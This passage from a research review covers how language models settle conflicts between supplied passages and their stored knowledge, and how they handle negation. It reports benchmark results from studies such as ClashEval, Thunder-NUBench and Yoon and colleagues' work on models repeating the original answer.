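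Longpre and colleagues also largely removed the habit by adding swapped passages to the training data, with the substitute as the correct answer. M on the training questions fell from 29.5 to 2.6 percent. On unaltered questions, accuracy rose from 32.9 to 40.0 percent when the answers were new, but fell from 70.9 to 64.9 percent on the training questions, where memorising had helped. The swaps taught T5 to change its answer, unlike the synonym training by Chen and colleagues, which had taught BERT to keep it.

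### Are swapped passages too easy to reject?

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, argue that a model may reject a swapped passage simply because it is incoherent. In their example, ChatGPT was given the sentence "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument" and asked for the capital of the United States. It answered "Washington D.C." The swap had replaced the name of the capital but left the monument and the country, both of which point to the old answer.

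To find out whether coherence matters, they had new passages written from scratch. Their procedure also ensures that the model really has a stored answer:

1. Ask the model a question without any evidence, and have it explain its answer.
2. Choose a different answer of the same type, and have ChatGPT write a passage supporting it.
3. Use an NLI model to check that the explanation and the new passage each support their own answer.
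4. Show the model its own explanation and ask again. Discard the question if the answer changes.

The model then receives the conflicting passage and chooses between its stored answer, the new answer and "uncertain". The researchers tested eight models from 2023 on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame.

When given passages with swapped entities, the models mostly still gave their stored answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. They mostly followed passages written from scratch. When they were given two such passages and no other evidence, the memorisation ratio was between 1.7 and 15.8 percent, with GPT-4 at 8.9 percent.

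This is good evidence that the older method overstated the models' tendency to keep their original answers. But coherence alone may not explain the difference, because the written passages also included support for the new answer. One stated that Néma was the capital of the Kingdom of France, cited the government's official website and mentioned a royal palace there. Swapping only changes the name in a passage. A fairer test would use short, coherent passages that state the new answer once, without support.

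Xie and colleagues conclude that false information easily deceives the models, but some of the new answers were true. The stored answers included mistakes, and GPT-4 had been wrong on 48.7 percent of the PopQA questions when given no evidence. When asked who produced the film *The Cardinal*, one model named Martin Ransohoff. The conflicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger, so changing the answer would correct a mistake.

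### When the evidence disagrees with itself

A partial swap puts both answers in the context. Xie and colleagues did the same with whole passages, combining some that supported the stored answer with others that supported the new one. The table gives the memorisation ratio on PopQA.

| Model | None of 2 passages supports the stored answer | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4% | 30% | 43% | 86% |
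| GPT-4 | 9% | 50% | 65% | 91% |
| PaLM 2 | 16% | 16% | 57% | 70% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 22% | 58% | 73% |

A single supporting passage was enough to bring back many of the stored answers. The researchers call this confirmation bias, but that is a little harsh when the evidence is evenly split, because prior knowledge is a reasonable way to decide between two equally credible passages. GPT-4 also kept its stored answer half the time when two passages out of three contradicted it. That is harder to defend, though it could be sensible if the fact were very well known.

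The effect of passage order can't be defended in the same way. PaLM 2 kept its stored answer 38.6 percent of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 72.2 percent when the conflicting passage came first. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 33.3 and 82.8 percent. GPT-4's rate changed by less than 2 percentage points. Researchers who swap only some mentions of a name should therefore vary which ones they change. Otherwise, a model that favours whichever name appears last could seem to be relying on memory.

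In a partial swap, the best answer to "Who wrote the book, according to the text?" is that the text names two people. That answer can't get credit on a multiple-choice test unless it is one of the options. An "uncertain" option isn't quite the same, because someone who has noticed the contradiction may be certain about it.

### Confidence and implausible answers

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied how far a false answer has to be from the truth before a model rejects it. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answer in the document, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changing names in ways that ranged from slight to absurd.

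The model accepted an altered answer less often the further it was from the answer it gave without the document. For example, one document gives 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document. It answered 45 mg when the dose in the document was changed to 45 mg, but 20 mg when the dose was changed to 300 mg. It also accepted "Sandra Gumulya" in place of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya but rejected "Sandy Bubbleyumya".

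On every topic, the models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answer. The researchers measured confidence as the probability the model gave its answer when it had no document. The steepest slope was −0.45, which means that raising this probability from 50 to 60 percent made the model 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow the document. On some topics the slope was only about −0.1, so a model's confidence often predicted its behavior only weakly.

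Wu and colleagues used this to correct the models' answers. They compared the probability of a model's answer without the document to the probability of its answer with the document, each relative to its usual range, and kept the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy on the conflicts rose from 61.5 to 75.4 percent, but the share of answers in which it wrongly kept its own answer over a correct document also rose, from 2.1 to 8.5 percent.

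The answer key isn't always reliable. One printed example gives the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of more than 700 km/h. GPT-4o accepted a time ten times as long, about eight minutes, and this was counted as an error even though it is more believable.

### Which answer counts as right

Longpre and colleagues expect the model to follow the passage, while Wu and colleagues expect it to give the true answer. The same reply can therefore count as a success in one study and a failure in the other. The table shows the *ClashEval* results for questions where the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong. The last column applies the memorisation ratio to these results.

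| Model | Kept its correct answer | Followed the false document | Neither | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 35% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 27% |

Claude Opus did best by the standard of Wu and colleagues, but it would be the worst by the standard of Longpre and colleagues because it has the highest memorisation ratio. According to the abstract of Wu and colleagues' paper, models override their own correct knowledge more than 60 percent of the time, but this is true of only two of the six models. Another table in that paper lists a "context bias" of 30.4 percent for GPT-4o, exactly half of 60.8, apparently because it also counts the conflicts in which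 the document was right.

These models date from 2024 and those of Xie and colleagues from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. *SynthWorlds* is more recent, but it can't update these figures because neither of its worlds has documents that contradict known facts. Fasolino's 2026 experiment does plant false values in retrieved passages, at several doses.

Following the text makes the most sense when the text is likely to be more reliable than the model's memory. On questions about news from March 2024, GPT-4o was right 8.8 percent of the time without the article and 97.1 percent with the correct one. Following the text is also correct if the user asks about a document's contents, or if the text is fiction.

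It makes more sense for a model to rely on its memory instead of a document when the document is probably wrong and the mistake would be serious, such as a drug dose multiplied by ten. But the conflicts in *ClashEval* were artificial, and false documents were far more common in them than in normal use. A model tuned to do well on such a test could rely too little on ordinary documents.

A model can avoid choosing between the document and its memory by reporting the conflict. It could report that the document gives 300 mg but that this is far above the usual maximum, so the user sees both the document's figure and a reason to check it. But a model's memory is often wrong. Without a document, GPT-4o answered only 46.7 percent of all the *ClashEval* questions correctly. If it reported every disagreement, it would cast doubt on a correct document more than half the time. It would do better to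 report only large discrepancies and those where it was confident, which are the cases in which the models already tended to reject the document.

The wording of the prompt can largely determine whether a model answers from the passage or from its own knowledge. Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 either to rely strictly on the document or to use its own judgement as well. Under the second instruction, it followed the document less often, and its confidence in its own answer had more effect on which answer it gave. A test can therefore ask each question twice, once as "According to the passage, who wrote the book?" and once as "Who really wrote the book?" If the passage names Wallace instead of Darwin, the right answers are "Wallace" and "Darwin", so a model that gives the same name both times has answered at least one question wrongly.

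## Inserting and removing negation

A model can usually answer correctly after an entity swap by copying the right name from the passage, but there may be nothing to copy after a researcher inserts a "not". The model has to work out which part of the sentence the "not" applies to and what the changed sentence implies.

### Cue, scope and form

The scope of a negation cue is the part of the sentence it applies to. A model can find the cue without finding its scope, so *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) tests the two skills separately. In one task the model picks out the cue, and in the other it receives a sentence with the cue marked and has to identify its scope.

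These variations on the bridge passage show why both matter.

| Sentence | Cue | Did the flood damage it? | Has it ever had damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge was not damaged in the flood. | not | No | Unclear |
| The bridge was undamaged after the flood. | un- | No | Unclear |
| The bridge was never damaged. | never | No | No |
| The bridge was damaged, but not in the flood. | not | No | Yes |
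| The flood, which did not reach the town, damaged the bridge. | not | Yes | Yes |
| The flood did not leave the bridge undamaged. | not, un- | Yes | Yes |

In the first sentence, "not" applies to the whole clause. In the fourth, it applies only to "in the flood", and in the fifth only to the part about the town. The last sentence is a double negation, in which the two cues cancel out.

*Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) calls negation clausal if it covers the whole clause and subclausal if it covers only part of it. It also distinguishes morphological negation, which uses affixes such as "un-" and "-less", from syntactic negation, which uses separate words such as "not" and "never". The two forms aren't always interchangeable. "Undamaged" and "not damaged" mean nearly the same thing, but "unhappy" is stronger than "not happy", because someone can be neither happy nor unhappy. For the same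 reason, "not unhappy" doesn't quite mean "happy".

### When "not" leaves the label unchanged

In the table's fifth sentence, the "not" doesn't change the answer because it negates something the question doesn't ask about. In NLI, a "not" can leave the answer unchanged in other ways. For example, the original bridge passage neither entails nor contradicts "The bridge is made of steel", and the same is true of "The bridge is not made of steel".

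Negating a premise can also turn an entailment into an open question instead of a contradiction. "Lind opened a stone bridge" entails "Lind opened a bridge", but "Lind did not open a stone bridge" doesn't contradict that conclusion, since he may have opened a wooden one.

Sentences joined by "and" behave similarly. The negation of "Lind opened the bridge and cut the ribbon" means that he left at least one of the two undone, without specifying which. A program that inserts "not" and reverses every label will therefore mislabel some examples.

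Not every contradiction is a negation. So and colleagues give the example of being born in France and being born in Italy. Both can't be true of the same person, but someone who wasn't born in France wasn't necessarily born in Italy.

### Fill-in-the-blank pairs and edited passages

The early tests for transformers used pairs of incomplete sentences. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2020) compared prompts such as "Birds can" and "Birds cannot", each followed by a blank. Models such as BERT often filled both blanks with the same word, producing "Birds cannot fly". In *What BERT Is Not*, Ettinger (2020) used pairs from experiments on human readers and found that BERT still favoured "bird" after "A robin is not a".

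These results show that "not" had little effect on the prediction, but the items are awkward because thousands of words truthfully complete "A robin is not a" and people rarely write such a sentence. A model that predicts likely text therefore has little basis for giving any of those words a high probability.

NLI avoids this problem because the model chooses among fixed labels. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) found that the standard datasets contained few negations and that a model could often ignore them and still choose the right label. They wrote new pairs in which the negation mattered, and the transformers of the time struggled with them.

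CondaQA (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) moved the test to whole passages. Crowdworkers wrote questions about what a negated statement implied, then wrote three edited versions of the passage, one that paraphrased the statement, one that changed the scope of the negation and one that removed the negation. The dataset has 14,182 questions. A model counts as consistent on a question only if it answers correctly for every version of the passage, as with the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues. The best model was consistent 42 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for people.

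ScoNe (She, Potts and colleagues, 2023) focused on the scope of negation. Each set has six NLI items with up to two negations, of which none, one or both affect the label. A model that only counts negations can't label a whole set correctly. RoBERTa solved the task after fine-tuning on many examples. InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, failed with most prompts but succeeded when it had to complete a short story that required the same kind of reasoning.

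### 381,300 true and false sentences

García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, generated 381,300 sentences from WordNet, a database of word meanings and the relations between them. About two thirds contain a negation. WordNet records that a bill is part of a bird, which gives a true sentence and, with "never", a false one. Replacing "birds" with an unrelated distractor, "human bodies", reverses both labels:

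- Bills are commonly part of birds. (true)
- Bills are never part of birds. (false)
- Bills are commonly part of human bodies. (false)
- Bills are never part of human bodies. (true)

The models answered "True" or "False". The table gives the percentage they got right for each kind of sentence. LLaMA had only learned to predict text, while Vicuna had also learned from conversations and Flan-T5 from instructions.

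| Model | Affirmative | Negated | Affirmative, distractor | Negated, distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 96.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 99.3 |
| Vicuna 13B | 83.1 | 85.1 | 78.0 | 2.6 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 86.1 | 96.1 | 94.6 | 6.2 |

LLaMA answered "True" to nearly everything. Flan-T5 could tell true affirmative sentences from false ones, but it answered "False" to almost every sentence with a negation. Without the last column, its score of 96.1 percent on ordinary negated sentences would look excellent.

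The results on antonyms confirm this. A sentence saying that two antonyms are not synonyms is true, but Flan-T5 got only 22 to 26 percent of these sentences right. It got 98 percent right when the two words were synonyms and the correct answer was "False".

The generated sentences are often strange. Two native speakers checked 220 of them, and one judged only 20 percent to be things a speaker might say, the other 46 percent. But both speakers agreed with the intended label about 90 percent of the time, so the strangeness doesn't explain scores of 3 or 6 percent.

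### Larger models doing worse

Inverse scaling means performance falls as models get larger. Jang, Ye and Seo reported it for negated prompts. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) studied it with NeQA, a set of multiple-choice questions containing negation.

A larger model can do worse on negated questions because it is more accurate on the original ones. Suppose each question has two options and the model gives the same answer with or without the "not". If it answers 60 percent of the original questions correctly, it will be right on 40 percent of the negated versions, because it is right only where it got the original wrong. If it answers 90 percent of the originals correctly, it will be right on only 10 percent of the negated versions.

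The decline reverses once models start to use the negation. If a model gets the original question right with probability k and independently applies the "not" with probability n, its accuracy on negated questions is kn + (1 − k)(1 − n). When k is 90 percent, increasing n from zero to 90 percent raises accuracy from 10 to 82 percent.

Zhang and colleagues explained their results similarly. Knowledge improved steadily with model size, but the ability to handle negation appeared more abruptly. As models grew, scores fell, rose, or fell and then rose, depending on the model family and the prompt. So inverse scaling was a stage in some model families rather than a general law.

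*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong and colleagues, 2023) combined several existing tests to examine whether models noticed negation in factual statements, handled synonyms and antonyms, and reasoned correctly about negated sentences. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and did poorly at all three tasks. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026), larger models did no better than smaller ones, or did worse, and only fine-tuning on instructions improved this pattern.

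### Choosing the negation of a sentence

Thunder-NUBench tests whether a model can pick out the standard negation of a long sentence from four options. The standard negation is true exactly when the original sentence is false. One original sentence describes chromosome 2 as the second-largest human chromosome, spanning more than 242 million base pairs. The correct option negates the claim that it is the second-largest. The other options negate only the claim about its length, contradict the sentence without using a negation, or paraphrase it.

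The table shows accuracy on the 1,261 test items, without worked examples. Guessing would score 25 percent.

| Model | With a short definition | With step-by-step instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.7% | 90.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.6% | 91.5% |
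| GPT-4.1 | 88.1% | 93.6% |

Eleven fluent English speakers averaged 78 percent on a sample of 50 items with the step-by-step instructions, with individual scores ranging from 58 to 96 percent. The best models therefore did better than the average participant. The Qwen3 family showed no sign of inverse scaling, as accuracy rose from 46 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 76 percent at 32 billion, with a slight dip at 1.7 billion.

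Most mistakes were about scope. With the short definition, in 71 percent of its errors, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the option that negated only part of the sentence. It chose this option for 53 percent of compound sentences. For "He submitted the report and attended the meeting", the partial negation is that he submitted the report but didn't attend the meeting. That would make the original false, but it isn't the exact negation, because the original would also be false if he had attended without submitting the report.

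This tests logic as much as reading. The step-by-step instructions, which explain how to negate "A and B", raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by 14.5 points on the same sentences. Some of its earlier mistakes evidently came from ambiguity about which kind of negation the test required.

Models also have difficulty with negation in languages other than English. In *Thunder-KoNUBench*, Jung, So and colleagues tested 47 models on a Korean benchmark and report that negation lowers their performance.

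### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on simple inferences about probability. In a typical item, they told the model that Savir must be at the party and asked whether it is incorrect that he will probably be there. The answer is no. In a second version, they replaced "incorrect" with "not correct", which on a literal reading doesn't change the answer.

The average accuracy was 52.3 percent with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6 percent with "not correct" or "not valid". The difference was much larger for some of the strongest models.

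| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid" | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | rises from 10% to 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | rises from 24% to 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | rises from 10% to 66% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | rises from 18% to 57% |

But "Is it not correct that he will probably be there?" often invites agreement, and a "yes" usually means that it is correct. If we score the questions that way, Sonnet's score rises from 17.5 to 82.5 percent and Opus's from 20.8 to 79.2 percent, both slightly higher than their scores with the prefix. These two models may have answered the question as many English speakers would understand it.

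Hasan and colleagues recognise this ambiguity, but it doesn't explain all the results. Gemma 4 31B would score 62.8 percent if its answers were marked on the rhetorical reading, well below its 91.5 percent with the prefix, so its answers fit neither reading consistently. "Is it not probable that...?" can also be rhetorical, yet accuracy on it was 56.5 percent, similar to most of the other negated forms. "Does it not follow that...?" was the exception among the five main forms, at 29.2 percent.

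Some of the answer key is also doubtful. One group of items states that Savir might be at the party and asks whether it is false that he will probably be there. The key gives "yes" as the correct answer, but "might" leaves the matter open. Such items affect the finding that only 9 of the 29 models did better than chance both on questions whose correct answer was "yes" and on those whose correct answer was "no", but only 10 did so with the negated questions removed. Most of the models favour one answer whether or not a negation is present. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the scores may understate what the models can do with it.

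### Telling a model how to read "not"

In everyday reasoning, "not" sometimes means that something is false and sometimes only that nobody has shown it to be true. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested whether models can follow a stated rule about this. The readings come apart when rules form a loop, as in this example:

- The alarm is on if the override is not on.
- The override is on if the alarm is not on.

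There are two consistent outcomes: either the alarm is on and the override is off, or the reverse. Is the alarm on?

| Reading | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Accept what holds in at least one consistent outcome | Yes |
| Skeptical | Accept only what holds in every consistent outcome | No |
| Well-founded | Leave undetermined whatever depends only on such a loop | Undefined |
| SLDNF | Treat a failed attempt to prove a statement as its negation | The search never ends |

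The researchers generated 120 sets of rules, used logic programs to compute the answer under each of four readings, and translated the rules into English. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly under all four. The older o4-mini was nearly perfect except on the well-founded reading, where it scored 81 percent, mainly because it treated "undefined" as "false".

Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31 and 74 percent, depending on the model and the reading. They also changed their answers in 54 to 67 percent of cases when the researchers reordered the rules. Even these scores can overstate the models' ability. If a loop has no consistent outcome, the skeptical answer is "yes", because there is no outcome in which the statement fails. Two of the open models got 23 and 25 of these 30 items right, but only 3 and 2 under the credulous reading,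 where the answer is "no". They had probably followed the rules forward to a "yes" without detecting the loop.

The perfect scores come from rule sets of one fixed size, so they don't show how the strongest models would perform on longer ones or on real regulations.

### Judging what someone should not do

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and has the chance to rob a store. The model has to agree or disagree with a proposal, either that he should rob the store or that he should not.

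The researchers counted disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action. By this measure, four small open-weight models endorsed the actions 24 percent of the time under "should" and 77 percent under "should not". The models therefore disagreed with each version about three quarters of the time. They may have ignored the "not", but a general habit of disagreeing would produce the same result.

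Disagreeing with both can be coherent, since an action may be neither required nor forbidden. Elkins and Chun considered this possibility, but human annotators found only one such answer among the 198 they read.

The annotators also found that 39 of the 102 answers the measure counted as endorsements were not endorsements, which makes the results less alarming. In 25 of those 39, the model's explanation opposed the action. The prompt never defined what the model was agreeing with, and the model had to give its decision before its reasons. An answer of "disagree" to "He should not rob the store" may have meant disagreement with robbing the store.

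By this measure, endorsement across the 16 models averages about 28 percent under "should" and 42 percent under "should not". According to the annotators' judgements, weighted to represent all the answers, the figures are 34 and 26 percent. These judgements don't show the rise, but the sample is too small to rule out an effect of the wording.

An often-cited figure of 100 percent comes from another framing, which changes more than the negation. In that framing, the proposal is that someone should not pursue a goal if it requires the action. The dilemmas also have the model make judgements about other people, so they don't test whether it obeys an instruction such as "do not delete this file".

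A companion audit, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), used the same framings with 23 models and found large shifts even though it asked the models to think through the ethics first. In comparisons of the same model with and without a reasoning mode, reasoning reduced the shifts in some cases but not all.

### What has improved

No model near the frontier now fails as LLaMA did in 2023, when it gave the same answer to almost every sentence. The strongest models can identify the exact negation of a complicated sentence and apply an unusual definition of "not" when the prompt states it. Larger models now do better than smaller ones. These conclusions come from new tests, not repeats of the old ones, so they show what current models can do but not how much any one model has improved.

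Models with up to about 8 billion parameters still often misread the scope of a negation. Much larger models remain sensitive to the form of the negation, even after accounting for ambiguous questions.

### Explanations for the failures

A common explanation is that negation is rare in training text. This is true of negative general facts, because hardly anyone has reason to write that bills are never part of human bodies. Negation overall is common, and So and colleagues cite an estimate that about a quarter of English sentences contain some form of it. García-Ferrero and colleagues add that a "not" usually helps little in predicting the other words in a sentence, so training does little to make a model track it.

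They tested whether more exposure helps by fine-tuning Vicuna on parts of their dataset. The table shows its accuracy on new sentences.

| Training sentences | Affirmative | Negated verb ("is not") | Negated elsewhere ("in no context") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative only | 95.7% | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| Negated only | 4.5% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| Affirmative and negated verbs | 95.4% | 95.5% | 79.5% |
| Affirmative and negated elsewhere | 95.8% | 94.9% | 95.6% |
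| All | 95.5% | 96.0% | 95.7% |

After training on only affirmative sentences, the model treated negated ones as if the negation weren't there. Training on only negated sentences had the opposite effect. Training on negation elsewhere in the sentence transferred almost perfectly to negated verbs, but training on negated verbs helped less with negation elsewhere. Training on one type of relation, such as that between parts and wholes, didn't carry over reliably to the others.

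García-Ferrero and colleagues conclude that exposure alone doesn't produce a general understanding of negation, which is fair for this kind of fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on a set without any negation does nothing to preserve a model's use of it, so we can't learn much from the first two rows about how much varied negation a model needs in its original training.

The evidence better supports the explanation that models rely on shortcuts. Flan-T5 answered "False" to nearly every negated sentence, much as NLI models learn to associate "not" with contradiction. Zhou and colleagues trace the wrong answers of open-weight models to late-layer attention that promotes simple shortcuts. When they disabled those attention modules, accuracy on negated questions improved greatly, which could not have happened if the models had never learned to process negation.

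Unnatural test items also explain some failures. InstructGPT did better on ScoNe's stories than on its NLI items, and much of the gap between "incorrect" and "not correct" may come from a question that people also interpret in two ways. But Flan-T5 and Vicuna did well on affirmative sentences from the same artificial templates, so strange wording can't have been their main problem.

### Training, prompting and paraphrase

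So and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on 3,772 sentences paired with their negations. When they scored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by which option it gave the highest probability as a continuation of the prompt, its accuracy rose from 46.4 to 77.1 percent. When it had to name the letter of the right option, accuracy rose only from 53.8 to 64.4 percent, about the same as from putting five worked examples in the prompt (65.2 percent). Some models got slightly worse at naming the letter. Fine-tuning helped most when the test resembled the training task, which was writing a negation. Fine-tuning hardly changed average scores on six general benchmarks.

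Bao and colleagues found a similar limit. Fine-tuning on worked solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's score from 18 to 40 out of 44 under the well-founded reading. When the same problems used abstract propositions instead of the kind of story the model had trained on, it scored 30 before fine-tuning and 28 after.

They also tried two methods that leave the model unchanged. In one, they asked it to label each item in the rules as true, false or undefined before answering. In the other, the model translated the rules into a formal program, which a separate logic solver then ran.

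| Model | Direct answer | States each value first | Translates for a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 59% | 82% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 62% | 69% | 89% |
| Llama3-8B | 49% | 62% | 74% |

The solver helped most because the models were better at translating the rules than at applying them. These percentages leave out responses that the researchers' software couldn't read. The method is also practical only for texts that can be turned into formal rules, which might include a benefits regulation but usually not a newspaper article.

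Another approach is to give the model a paraphrase without the negation, such as "The bridge came through the flood intact" for "The bridge was not damaged in the flood". Rezaei and Blanco (2024), in *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding*, generated such paraphrases automatically and reported improvements on CondaQA and five other language tasks. The paraphrase has to keep the exact meaning of the original. Turning "She was not happy with the repairs" into "She was angry about the repairs" removes the negation but adds a new claim.

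## Why models repeat the original answer under negation

A language model that correctly names Madrid as the capital of Spain often gives the same answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", even though almost any other city would be right. Yoon and colleagues measured how often recent models do this, looked for the cause inside four of them and trained one to do it less.

### Building and scoring the questions

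The questions come from six existing datasets. PopQA and RippleEdits ask about facts, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds ask about invented people and places described in accompanying documents, and GQA and PTR ask about pictures. A program negated each question in four ways:

- What is not the capital of India?
- What isn't the capital of India?
- What is never the capital of India?
- What is by no means the capital of India?

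GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, then checked that each negated question was grammatical and unambiguous and that the negation applied to the whole original question. It rejected 17 percent of the 126,756 pairs, which left 105,048. Most of the rejected questions contained "never", which also covers the past. For example, a former capital is not the capital today, but it is false that it was never the capital.

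Each answer then went through up to three checks:

1. Did the model answer the original question correctly?
2. If so, did its answer to the negated question have a different meaning?
3. If so, was the new answer the right kind of thing, such as a city?

The first check is necessary because a model that wrongly names Barcelona as the capital of Spain can truthfully repeat "Barcelona" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. The third check does not test whether the new answer is true, but for most of these questions nearly any other answer of the right kind would be true.

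Luna also scored the answers. On a sample from Gemma 3 12B, its judgements about repetition matched the majority of three human annotators 98 percent of the time, so scoring errors probably explain little of the result.

### How often the models repeated themselves

| Model | Original questions right | Repeated the answer | Changed it | New answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
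| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 47.1% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 60.3% | 95.3% |

The models' main problem was failing to change the original answer. When they did change it, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind. Larger Gemma models changed their answers more often than smaller ones, so there is no inverse scaling within that family.

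Llama and OLMo can't process images, so their averages cover only the four text datasets. On those four, Luna changed its answer 42 percent of the time, slightly less often than OLMo.

The averages also weight every dataset equally, although SynthWorlds supplied only 840 of the pairs. On those pairs, every model changed its answer less than half the time. Without SynthWorlds, the average rises from 60 to 65 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 48 to 51 percent for Luna.

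The two commercial models were not the strongest available, so these results don't show how often the strongest models repeat the original answer. According to OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.6 Luna*, Luna roughly corresponds to the "nano" tier of earlier GPT-5 families. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* lists that model, released on 30 June 2026, as legacy.

### Confidence and favourite answers

Among the open-weight models, repetition generally became more common as confidence in the original answer rose, although the strength of the relationship varied. Yoon and colleagues measured confidence by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. This pattern would happen if adding "not" lowered Madrid's score by a roughly fixed amount, because Madrid would still rank first if its lead was large enough. A person who is certain that Madrid is the capital, by contrast, should find it especially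 easy to rule out.

The models also tended to give certain answers to negated questions more than others, which the researchers call negation bias. For example, a model that usually answers "Paris" when asked for a city that is not the capital will be right about Spain and wrong about France. For each type of question, the researchers found each model's most common answer under negation. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and dataset, the model changed its answer less often when this most common answer was also the original answer.

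This comparison is partly circular, because repeated answers count towards the model's favourite. For example, a model may repeat "blue" especially often because it is confident about blue objects. Those repetitions can make "blue" its most common answer under negation, even if it has no preference for "blue" when the object is red. A cleaner test would count an answer towards the favourite only on questions where it isn't the original answer.

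### Could the model take "not" for a slip?

A person asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" might suspect a typing error and answer "Madrid", since that is probably what the questioner wanted to know. Models may repeat the original answer for the same reason, and the benchmark can't rule this out. The instructions for Luna's check were not to reject a question just for being unusual, and there is no human score on the same questions. The paper also doesn't give the prompt used to collect the answers, so it's unclear whether the models were told to take the questions literally.

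Language models sometimes interpret a sentence as if it were worded differently. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), the December 2022 version of ChatGPT usually interpreted sentences like "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as if a "to" were missing. But both ChatGPT and people were less likely to treat a "to" in a sentence as extra. Treating "not" as a slip also means assuming an extra word, so this result only weakly supports the explanation that models do so.

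A model might also ignore the "not" without judging what the person meant. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), models given a second task while reading often misread sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail" as the plausible event that the content words suggest. Yoon and colleagues added no second task, so the models in their experiment may not have ignored words in this way.

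Claude Sonnet 5 answered every question correctly when Bao and colleagues gave it an explicit rule for reading "not". It can evidently apply the word, at least in short sets of rules, so its 40 percent repetition rate may depend a lot on how it interprets the question. Asking models to "name a city that is not the capital of Spain" would be a good check, because they are unlikely to read its "not" as a mistake. Yoon and colleagues built a version of their questions that used an instruction instead of a negation word, but left it out of the benchmark.

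The paper doesn't report whether the commercial models reasoned before answering. Anthropic states that adaptive thinking is on by default in Sonnet 5. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, reasoning effort defaults to medium, but users can set it to "none". If the researchers kept the defaults, the models repeated their answers despite having a chance to reason about the "not", which would make a simple oversight less likely. If they turned reasoning off, the results may understate what the models can do. The reasoning text, where available, could show whether a model mentioned the "not" and then disregarded it.

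### From "not" to "Paris"

To see how a model arrives at a new answer, Yoon and colleagues studied cases where it had successfully changed its answer. They mainly analyzed Gemma 3 12B and ran further tests on Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

They used activation patching and related interventions, and measured how much of the negation's effect each one reversed. The effect is the change that "not" makes to the difference between the log-probabilities of "Paris" and "Madrid".

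For "What is not the capital of Spain?", their account goes as follows:

1. In the early layers, attention carries information from "not" to "the capital of", the words that name the kind of answer. Patching this path reversed up to 15.1 percent of the effect.
2. In the middle layers, those words pass information to the last token of the prompt. Patching this path reversed up to 21.9 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for the direct path from "not" to the last token.
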